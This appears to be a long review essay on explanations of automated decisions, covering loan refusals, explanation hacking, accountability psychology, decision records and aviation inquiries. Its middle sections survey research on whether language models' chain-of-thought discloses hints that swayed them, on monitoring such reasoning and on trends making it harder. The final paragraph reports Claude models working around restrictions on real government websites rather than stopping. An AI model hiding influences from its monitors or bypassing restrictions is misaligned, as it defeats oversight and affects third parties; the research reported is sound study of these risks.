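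In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if, for someone who already knows the decision, it narrows down how the model could treat other cases. They prove that several common kinds of explanation are not informative if the model can be arbitrarily complex. For instance, a bank might truthfully tell an applicant that an income of $45,000 would have been enough. If nothing limits how abruptly the model's output can change, the applicant can't even infer that $45,100 would be enough. The applicant can infer this if the bank also guarantees that a $100 difference in income never changes the score by more than one point, and that $45,000 clears the cut-off by five. A reviewer should therefore ask for facts about the model's stability as well as the explanation. Günther and colleagues add that uninformative explanations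 may not be much of a problem in debugging, presumably because an engineer can test what they suggest.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) likewise finds that counterfactuals, LIME and the related method Anchors are of limited value for contesting decisions, but *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) answers critics who dismiss such explanations as mere rationalisations. The disagreement is limited because Bordt and colleagues regard medical diagnosis as largely cooperative. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis wants to find its weaknesses, whereas a hospital defending it against a patient's complaint may not.

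### Explanation hacking

An organisation can also select explanations misleadingly without meaning to deceive anyone. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares this to p-hacking, in which scientists keep collecting data or switching variables until a result becomes statistically significant. When a bank refuses an application, software may generate thousands of counterfactuals for that decision, and the bank must filter them. If the bank searches until it finds one that suits its own interests or the applicant's wishes, that counterfactual reveals little about why the bank refused.

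Sullivan and Kasirzadeh are especially worried about recourse. In one example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mainly because of age. The applicant would have received the loan if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. The applicant can act only on the explanation about debt and income, so a bank that aims to give useful advice will choose it. But this explanation conceals the main reason, which the applicant might have been able to challenge, and makes the refusal look like the applicant's responsibility. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to a landlord whose building burns because it contains illegal flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture away from the walls and installed fountains.

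They propose an "understanding-first" alternative, in which an organisation should always explain the main factors behind a decision, even those the person can't change. The organisation can also offer advice, but should label it a recommendation. They also want the people who design explanation methods to register their assumptions in advance and stick to the method, even when it produces an unwelcome explanation.

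Sullivan and Kasirzadeh consider the objection that if several counterfactuals are true, none can be *the* reason. They reply that true reasons can still differ in importance. But importance may itself depend on the method used to measure it. In the three rankings of the factors in the invented loan model, the default was either the most important factor or the least. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that they have no procedure for finding the main factors, and that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool for it.

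Registration only stops the bank from choosing a method after seeing the case. This avoids part of this problem because nobody has to know which method is best. However, the bank could try several methods on old cases and register the most flattering one, which is a reason to let a regulator choose instead.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also oppose interfaces that let people explore counterfactuals freely, whereas Huang and Grote want to let decision subjects test a few changes themselves. Who does the searching seems to matter a great deal, because a bank can hide discrimination by searching for a harmless explanation. If an applicant searches for a suspicious one, the resulting complaint may be weak, but the reviewer can examine and reject it.

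### What engineers lose

Reviewers have good reasons to want explanations that are short, stable and easy to defend. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes as far as to argue that, where institutions must reason consistently, an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none. But an explanation that meets these demands can leave out much of what an engineer needs:

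- Rare causes. Suppose a fault in converting foreign currencies causes five of a bank's 1,000 refusals. If the bank selects its reasons from a short standard list, those five letters will give "insufficient income", like hundreds of others. An engineer who counts the reasons will see nothing unusual.
- Uncertainty. Suppose an attribution method puts the default first with six random seeds out of ten and debt first with the other four. A bank that always uses the same seed can reproduce its answer for any reviewer, but the engineer no longer sees that the ranking is unstable. The bank may also leave out how uncertain the model itself was.
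- Interactions between features. The Shapley values in the invented example give debt and credit history 15 points each. An engineer might infer that clearing the debt would lower the score from 54 to 39, which still means refusal. In fact it would lower it to 24, and the bank would approve the loan, because debt counts only in combination with a short credit history.
- Embarrassing faults. In 50 of the faulty loan system's refusals, the bank could truthfully report "default and high debt", which was sufficient to justify the decision. Reporting the false credit history instead would have led to the repair.

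The bank can preserve all of this information by storing it separately and giving it to its engineers. But a reviewer may be able to demand those records, which gives the bank an incentive not to create them. This is an inference from the bank's interests, and none of these studies measured how often banks avoid creating such records.

### When people expect to justify themselves

The strongest reply to these worries is that people may make better decisions if they know someone will review those decisions. Psychologists have tested this idea extensively, and *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces people's biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. The effect depends largely on whether people have already committed themselves and whether they know what their audience thinks.

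*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested both factors with 325 people. They gave their views on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some believed their answers were confidential, while others expected to justify their views to another participant, whose own views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after stating a position. Coders then rated the complexity of those thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric would score 1, while someone who saw a case for it but worried about executing the innocent would score 3.

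| Expected audience | Thoughts written before stating a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When people expected to face someone whose views they didn't know, they thought in more complex ways, but only if they had not yet taken a position. If they had, the same expectation made their thinking simpler, and they mostly listed reasons why they were right. People who knew their audience's views and had not yet taken a position tended to move towards those views. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is more liberal, their positions averaged about 5.5 for a liberal audience and 4.4 for a conservative one, compared with 4.8 when they expected no audience. Their private thoughts moved too, so they weren't simply pretending to agree.

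The improvement was modest, since even the best group averaged well below 3, and complex thinking is not always correct. But Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements were less overconfident and relied less on first impressions. They also cite one with the opposite result, in which decision-makers with insecure jobs and a sceptical board were the most likely to put more money into a failing policy.

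In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said they do so only when people expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A loan officer comes close to meeting these conditions when recording reasons before deciding, for a reviewer whom someone else will choose later, but not when answering a complaint about a past refusal.

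Organisations may find it especially hard to meet the condition that reviewers' views be unknown, because they often learn what their reviewers accept. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies simulated a meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

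All these experiments measured individuals. Applying their results to a bank requires assumptions, because different people may build the model, approve the cut-off and write to the applicant. A lawyer who defends a refusal has a professional duty to do so, but has not personally committed to the decision. Colleagues might correct one another's biases or reinforce them. Hall (2015), a later review, also concentrates on individuals. Lerner and Tetlock say that research could help to solve the practical problem of how to structure accountability within organisations.

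If the findings do carry over, the timing of review matters a great deal for automated decisions. Only the people who choose the model, the data and the cut-off can benefit from expecting a review, and they usually make those choices months before any given application. By the time an applicant complains, the bank has already committed to them.

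## Reasons stated by language models

A loan officer who records reasons before deciding has less opportunity to fit them to the decision afterwards. Some language models, called reasoning models, also write before they answer. They generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, in which they may restate the question, try an approach, check the arithmetic and start again. If a bank used such a model to recommend whether to grant loans, this text might look like the record of reasons that a reviewer would want.

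A chain of thought can help to produce the answer. Each token that a model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that writes "debts are 45 per cent of income" can use that figure several sentences later. But the model also does much computation inside its layers for every token, and none of it appears in the text. MYCIN's history tree recorded the steps the program had taken, whereas a chain of thought may contain some of the model's steps along with others that made no difference to the answer.

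Developers read a model's stated reasoning to find out what it is about to do and to correct it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* holds that this can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone. According to the UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical to have one AI system review another's actions and reasoning so as to stop it before it causes harm. Users read stated reasons to justify a decision. For example, a loan officer who sees sensible steps leading to "refuse" takes them as support for refusing.

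Developers and users may not be reading the same text, because a model's stated reasons come in several forms:

- The full reasoning is everything the model writes before its answer. Developers can read it, but many companies do not show it to users.
- The summary is a shorter version that the company shows to users instead. A different model may write it.
- A later explanation is what the model writes when someone asks why it gave its answer. By then the answer is fixed, much as it was for the reconstructed explanations that Wick and Thompson proposed for expert systems.

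### The planted-hint experiment

Researchers usually don't know the true cause of a model's answer, so they can't check the stated reasons against it. The planted-hint experiment gets round this by supplying a cause:

1. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, but add a hint that points to one of the wrong options. The hint might be that a Stanford professor favours option C.
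3. They check whether the answer has changed to the option in the hint. If it has, they conclude that the hint influenced the model.
4. In those cases only, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a reader can't assume that longer reasoning discloses more. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) led a model to exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

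Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and it also depended on the kind of hint:

| What the hint tells the model | Reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
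| An expert believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models mentioned the hints at the top of the table least often, and these hints most resemble ordinary influences in an office. A loan file could easily contain an earlier refusal or a colleague's opinion, but is much less likely to contain a stolen answer key.

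The exact rates depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Anthropic's. Young suggests as reasons that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new test counted more texts as mentioning the hint. Classifying the same 10,276 cases differently raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. The finding that every model sometimes omitted an influence is more reliable than any one percentage.

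Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user would see. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The search was crude. The models were also instructed only to select an answer, not to defend it, so they had little reason to repeat the hint. Still, someone who read only the final answers would have missed most of the influences that a developer could find in the reasoning.

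Models' stated reasoning can also be unfaithful when no hints are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard test questions and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

### Correct answers with unmentioned causes

The hints in these experiments point to wrong answers because that makes their influence easy to detect. In practice, a hint may well be right. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. When a hint is helpful, a reader may see a correct answer with a valid argument and be unable to tell that the model got the answer from the hint.

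Suppose a loan file contains a note from a branch employee: "Looks like a decline to me." The bank's model recommends refusal and cites a recent default and high debt. Both claims are true, and the bank's rule requires refusal on those grounds. But without the note, the model would have overlooked the default and recommended approval.

This refusal should stand, like the 50 justified refusals from the faulty loan system, but an engineer needs to know about the note. Running the same case again without the note would reveal its influence, which even careful checking of the stated reasons against the file and the rule would miss. If the rule permitted refusal but didn't require it, the note would also matter to the complaints officer, because applicants with identical finances could get different results.

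### Hints that need working out

Models may leave less out of their written reasoning in the cases where omissions would be most dangerous. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this reasoning sometimes only rationalises an answer the model has already settled on. But they also argued that if a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps, the text is part of the computation, so the steps have to appear there.

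Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could usually answer. They added either a simple hint, which stated a wrong answer, or a complex hint, which gave a calculation whose result identified the wrong answer. They measured how often each model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint.

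With simple hints, this excess ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points across the models and was highest for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always mentioned them. This is encouraging for developers, since a harmful plan would often take some working out. However, the experiment can't show whether a model didn't follow a complex hint because it couldn't solve it or because working through the steps made it less likely to follow the hint.

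Dhoot and colleagues also found that how often a model follows hints does not predict how often it fails to mention them in its reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but mentioned them at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 followed them moderately often and had the highest omission rate. A bank that tested only whether a model was easy to sway would therefore learn little about whether the model's reasoning would reveal the influence.

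Where the hint appears also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's own leanings. The evidence was either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool had retrieved. In some cases it stated the leanings outright, and in others the model had to infer them from material such as emails.

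Their standard was stricter than Young's. Reasoning can mention a preference once and then argue for it throughout, without any indication that the model is tailoring its answer. Gema and colleagues therefore counted only reasoning that recorded a decision to tailor the answer. From this they calculated how often an influence goes unrecorded:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

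If half the answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of those record the decision, then 30 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference without recording the decision.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a user message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

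A model that helps with loans would get most of its information through tools that retrieve credit files, emails and notes. Its reasoning may not show which of these documents affected the recommendation, so the bank needs to keep everything the model retrieved in the decision record.

### Predicting the next answer

Stated reasons can omit a cause and still be useful to developers. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to act consistently with their own explanations, treats an explanation as useful if it helps an outsider predict how the model will respond to related inputs. Its example is a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This is a foolish policy, and stating it would not justify the refusals. But if the statement is accurate, a developer can use it to predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones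 it will accept.

This leads to a forward-looking test, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out formally. A predictor P, either a person or another model, sees a question x, the model's answer y and a related question x′, and predicts the model's answer to x′. The predictor then tries again with the explanation e:

- without the explanation: ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)
- with the explanation: ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

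The value of the explanation is how much more accurate the second prediction is than the first. This is similar to Guo and colleagues' value of a signal, but it measures what an actual predictor gains rather than what an ideal predictor could gain.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the most that was possible. If A₀ is the accuracy without explanations and A₁ the accuracy with them, the score is

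(A₁ − A₀) ÷ (1 − A₀)

For instance, a rise from 70 to 79 per cent gives 0.09 ÷ 0.30, so the explanations eliminate 30 per cent of the errors.

They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. A pair might describe two patients who differ only in age. Five other language models made the predictions. For every model tested, explanations eliminated between 11 and 37 per cent of the prediction errors. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the reasoning text instead of the explanation written for users. No explanation could have eliminated all the errors, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question.

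Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Many people would accept the stated principle as a justification for the first choice, and a reviewer who saw only that choice would have no reason to doubt that the principle governed the model's behaviour.

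Mayne and colleagues treat predictive value as a measure of faithfulness, but another of their results suggests caution. They replaced each model's explanation with one by a different model for the same answer. The replacements were worse by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, on a score of 30 to 36 per cent. A model with no access to the computation being explained could therefore provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but most of the benefit seems to come from stating sensible reasons for the answer.

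People may benefit less than other models do. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4 per cent without explanations and 63.4 per cent with them, a difference of 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation contained a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

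When language models made the predictions instead, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weak predictor and 15 for a stronger one. Step-by-step reasoning was no more useful than an explanation requested afterwards. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may give better explanations. But extra confidence without extra accuracy is a particular risk for reviewers, who seldom get feedback on their judgements.

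In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied the test to behaviour that arose without any planted cause. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 read a short program and, in 26 of 30 attempts, wrongly described the range of numbers that a function could return. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

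Other models then tried to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Three tools that describe a model's activations in words, including sparse autoencoders, did not make these predictions better than predictions from the conversation alone. Explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

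Karvonen and colleagues also warn against relying too much on planted hints. They cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points in hint experiments but by only 2 on more general questions. Their own test found no evidence of self-knowledge, because a model trained on data about another model's behaviour predicted the other model just as well as that model predicted itself.

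### Rewarding reasons that look acceptable

Developers can train models to write better answers, and they might try to train them to write better reasons too. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can teach it to produce such reasoning while it continues the unwanted behaviour. Dhoot and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) as evidence of this risk.

Such training would make the text more reassuring to users and less informative to developers. A bank that selects the most convenient of several valid explanations can keep the others on file, but training changes what the model writes, so developers may have no franker version to consult.

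Ordinary training can also affect stated reasons. Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo 3, whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. After the stage in which it learned from worked examples, the model followed hints more than at any other stage, but its reasoning was also the most open about it. It would often work out the right answer, note the conflict with the hint and then give way. The next stage trained it on comparisons between better and worse responses. It then followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present the result as its own. To a reviewer, the later version's reasoning would look more like a justification. (This is only one family of models, and others may differ.)

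Developers' main precaution is to avoid rewarding or penalising the reasoning text itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to read a model's reasoning a fragile opportunity and urges developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

Developers can break this rule by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded reasoning text while training some of its models. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside review, judged that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI has also set up a system meant to prevent this from happening again.

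Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output rather than for acceptability, without using a monitor's verdict. The training made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning had previously become harder to monitor. This reward is close to what the prediction test measures, so it should help developers more directly than it helps people who have to decide whether an output was acceptable.

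### The trend in late 2026

In early 2026, the outlook for reading models' reasoning seemed fairly good. OpenAI reported in March that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning when asked to. It took this as a sign that models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning.

By the end of the year, the outlook for monitoring models through their reasoning was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that predict text better before any further training can do more without written reasoning, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their reasoning. Wang and colleagues call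 both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from testing models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

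This trend undermines the reassuring result about complex hints, which depends on models needing to write out their working. Models already differ in how much they need to do this. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiments, written reasoning greatly improved most models' accuracy on hints that involved long multiplication, but improved Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12 percentage points. The models usually mentioned such hints even when they could have solved them without writing anything. Dhoot and colleagues suspect this habit comes from training and warn that different training could remove it.

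Users might not notice when a model no longer needs to write out its reasoning, because it can still write a persuasive case for its answer, and that case may be correct. Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. In the loan case, a complaints officer could still check the default and the debt against the bank's rule. But to find out whether the employee's note changed the recommendation, someone would have to rerun the case several times without the note, using the version of the model that made the recommendation.

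## Arrangements that try to serve both purposes

Whether anyone can rerun a loan case without the employee's note depends on choices the bank made before the applicant complained, such as which model to use, what to store and who may see it. A bank can make those choices with both its engineers and its reviewers in mind. XPLAIN's developers did something similar by keeping medical causes and prescribing principles in one structure, but they had to supply that knowledge by hand. Models that learn from data don't come with such a structure, so organisations that use them need other arrangements.

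### Models that everyone can read

One option is to avoid opaque models, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). One of her reasons is that post hoc explanations are not fully faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary, and one that matches in 90 per cent of cases is wrong about one person in ten. Even when it gives the right output, it may cite the wrong features. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes how this could happen with a system that predicts reoffending. Age and ethnicity are correlated in the data, so an explanation that cites age predicts many of the outputs correctly, although the system uses ethnicity.

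The rest of Rudin's argument concerns accuracy. People often assume that an accurate model has to be opaque, but Rudin holds that this is usually untrue for data in tables with meaningful columns. One of Rudin's examples is a list of rules that an algorithm derived from criminal records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
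- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list was about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret program in the *Loomis* case, and is easier to use without mistakes. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 items of information about a person. If staff enter each item wrongly 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is about 73 per cent for 130 items (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and about 3 per cent for the three items in the rule list. Fewer inputs help both the person checking them for a complaint and the engineer tracing an error.

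Later evidence mostly supports Rudin's view about tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven common types of model with seven that add up a separate curve for each feature, much as a scorecard adds up points. It found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability across 20 datasets. The evidence is much weaker for images and free text. A single pixel or word means little by itself, so a bank that wants software to read applicants' letters can't replace a language model with a few simple rules.

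Interpretable models may also help people less than expected. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell and colleagues found that users could find opaque models with explanations as understandable as interpretable models, possibly because extra information confused people.

Even with a model that everyone understands, someone has to choose which reasons to report. Suppose the rule list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with four earlier offences. The first rule produces this prediction from his age and sex, but his four offences would have produced the same prediction under the third rule. A court that preferred not to mention his sex could truthfully cite the offences alone. If an engineer deleted the first rule, the prediction for this man would stay the same, but the predictions for other young men would change.

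The readable model's advantage is that his lawyer can discover the omission by reading four lines. A court could also avoid choosing which reasons to give by printing the whole list in every letter. That would be impractical for a model with 20 curves, so a bank that used one would have to select reasons much as lenders already do under Regulation B.

### One record, several explanations

A bank that keeps an opaque model can still store one good record of each decision and draw a different explanation from it for each reader. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) defines a record as sufficient if it is true and if someone who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, tell how far to rely on it, work it out again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions that the record should answer from these four uses, arguing that a record that leaves any of them unanswered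 is inadequate for at least one use.

The table applies the questions to one of the 50 justified refusals from the faulty loan system, whose software treated a missing credit file as a short credit history.

| Question | What the record might contain |
|---|---|
| 1. Who asserted what? | The lending system classed the applicant as ineligible |
| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | Eligibility depended on facts the bank still had to check |
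| 3. What material did the decision use? | Payment records and a statement of debts |
| 4. Who or what decided? | The system, under a policy that the head of lending approved |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Refuse after a recent default if debt is high or credit history is short; this applicant had a default and a short history |
| 6. What was the outcome, and where and for how long does it hold? | Refusal, for this application only |
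| 7. What does the outcome not establish? | That the applicant would have failed to repay |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | The recorded facts are correct |
| 9. Can anyone work the decision out again? | Yes, from the stored inputs and software version |
| 10. Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | With the complaints officer, by showing an error of fact or in applying the rule |

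The fifth answer relies on a credit history, but the third lists no credit file. A careful complaints officer would notice the gap and ask for the file. Software could also detect it, because one of Brandes's proposed automatic checks compares the evidence a rule needs with the evidence the record lists. If every record named the credit file as a required input, that check would flag all 200 faulty refusals, giving the engineer a list of the affected cases and the officer a reason to look again at this one.

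But automatic checks have limits. Brandes wrote three sample records and made 164 altered versions, each with a single defect. A basic format check rejected the 51 versions that lacked a required section but accepted the other 113. It even accepted a record in which all 19 fields that should answer the ten questions were empty. Three further checks caught the remaining defects, but this is unsurprising because Brandes designed the checks and the defects together.

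No check of the record alone can show that it is true. Brandes altered one record by changing a dissenting vote to agreement, and it still passed every check. Only a comparison with a log that someone else kept would have exposed the change. Another record accurately described a decision in which a system had misapplied its own rule. That record also passed, but a reader who applied the rule to the listed evidence would find the mistake. A sufficient record can therefore describe a wrong decision and help someone overturn it.

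Real records often contain much less information. European law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict someone's content, and to submit a version to a public database. Brandes examined 25 of these statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. Under a stricter reading, the number was 24. One platform filled the required field for the facts with the French word for "empty". None of the statements mentioned how to challenge the decision, though the separate notice to the user has to include that. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the results.

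People may also change what they write when they know others will read it. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues in which some described co-workers who adjusted or falsified records, although most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. This would harm engineers as much as reviewers, since both would rely on the same false records.

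### Letting decision subjects query the model

If the model and its inputs are stored, people can also use them to answer questions that nobody thought of when the decision was made. Huang and Grote propose letting people subject to a decision test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. A rejected job applicant could check whether a better personality test score would have led to an interview, and then whether being of a different race would have. This would prevent the employer from choosing the one explanation that suited it.

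Queries are limited because someone who makes enough of them could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive facts about other people. Methods that protect privacy work only if the number of queries is small, but a person allowed fewer queries is less likely to find what they need. Huang and Grote would set the limit according to how much is at stake.

People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows every detail of their life but not which detail matters. They suggest giving people a summary of the features the model relies on most and, at greater expense, a case worker who knows the law, the model and earlier complaints.

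A case worker could also help an applicant learn more from a few queries. Suppose the applicant suspects that one of ten characteristics determined the outcome. Testing them one at a time could take ten queries. The applicant could instead change all ten at once and, if the outcome improves, test half of them, then keep halving the group that contains the cause. This takes at most five queries in total. It works only if one characteristic is enough to change the outcome and the other changes don't cancel its effect.

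An applicant to the faulty loan system whose credit history is actually long might ask, "Would you have approved the loan if my credit history were long?" For the 150 applicants whom the bank wrongly refused, the answer is yes, so they would know that the bank had the wrong facts. The 50 with high debt would be told no, because the debt and the default are enough for refusal. They would correctly learn that the refusal stands, but they would get no hint of the fault. Queries of this kind therefore work better for contesting a decision than for repairing a system, although a bank that kept a log of them might notice that many people were asking about credit history.

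Huang and Grote accept that their proposal could expose business secrets, and that people who already have advantages may be better at using what they learn to get the outcome they want. They present the proposal as one possible form of support, and conclude more firmly that counterfactuals by themselves are not an easy solution.

### Separate inquiries

A bank's staff may hesitate to tell an engineer what went wrong if a complaints officer will also read their account. Aviation deals with this problem by holding separate inquiries into causes and blame. Yao's example of an accident report that serves both purposes therefore covers only one of the two inquiries.

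Annex 13 to the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the rules for investigating aircraft accidents. Under the annex, the only objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still assign blame or liability in separate proceedings. The investigators' final report is public.

Annex 13 also restricts the use of what investigators collect. Protected material includes cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, private medical information and the investigators' opinions. A country may release it for other purposes only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. The reasoning is that people speak more openly when what they say is unlikely to be used to convict them.

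England's High Court applied such a test after a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people. The police asked the court for material that the accident investigators held. In 2016 the court released film from cameras in the aircraft but withheld the pilot's statements to investigators, because releasing them could discourage others from speaking candidly. The distinction makes sense because the expected audience may affect what a witness says but not what a camera records.

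The best evidence that protection encourages candour comes from incident reporting, which is related to accident investigation but not the same. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reporting of aviation incidents mandatory, confidential and largely free of punishment. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, states that Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The law also created a duty to report, so protection alone can't explain the increase. Flying has become much safer since 1944, but better aircraft, training and regulation all contributed, so it is hard to tell how much the separation of inquiries added.

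Separation can keep useful evidence from reviewers. If a bank completely protected its engineers' inquiry into the faulty loan system, the 150 people it wrongly refused would lose the quickest proof of the error. American law offers a possible compromise. Courts may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a claim for damages, but they may use its investigators' factual reports. A bank could likewise share its logs and the list of affected cases with the complaints officer, and protect only what staff said to the engineers, since the person who wrote the faulty step may need that protection to speak candidly.

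### An AI company investigates itself

AI has no equivalent of Annex 13. Even the AI Act's rules on serious incidents leave the provider to investigate its own system. In a recent case, a company did so voluntarily.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In most cases Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

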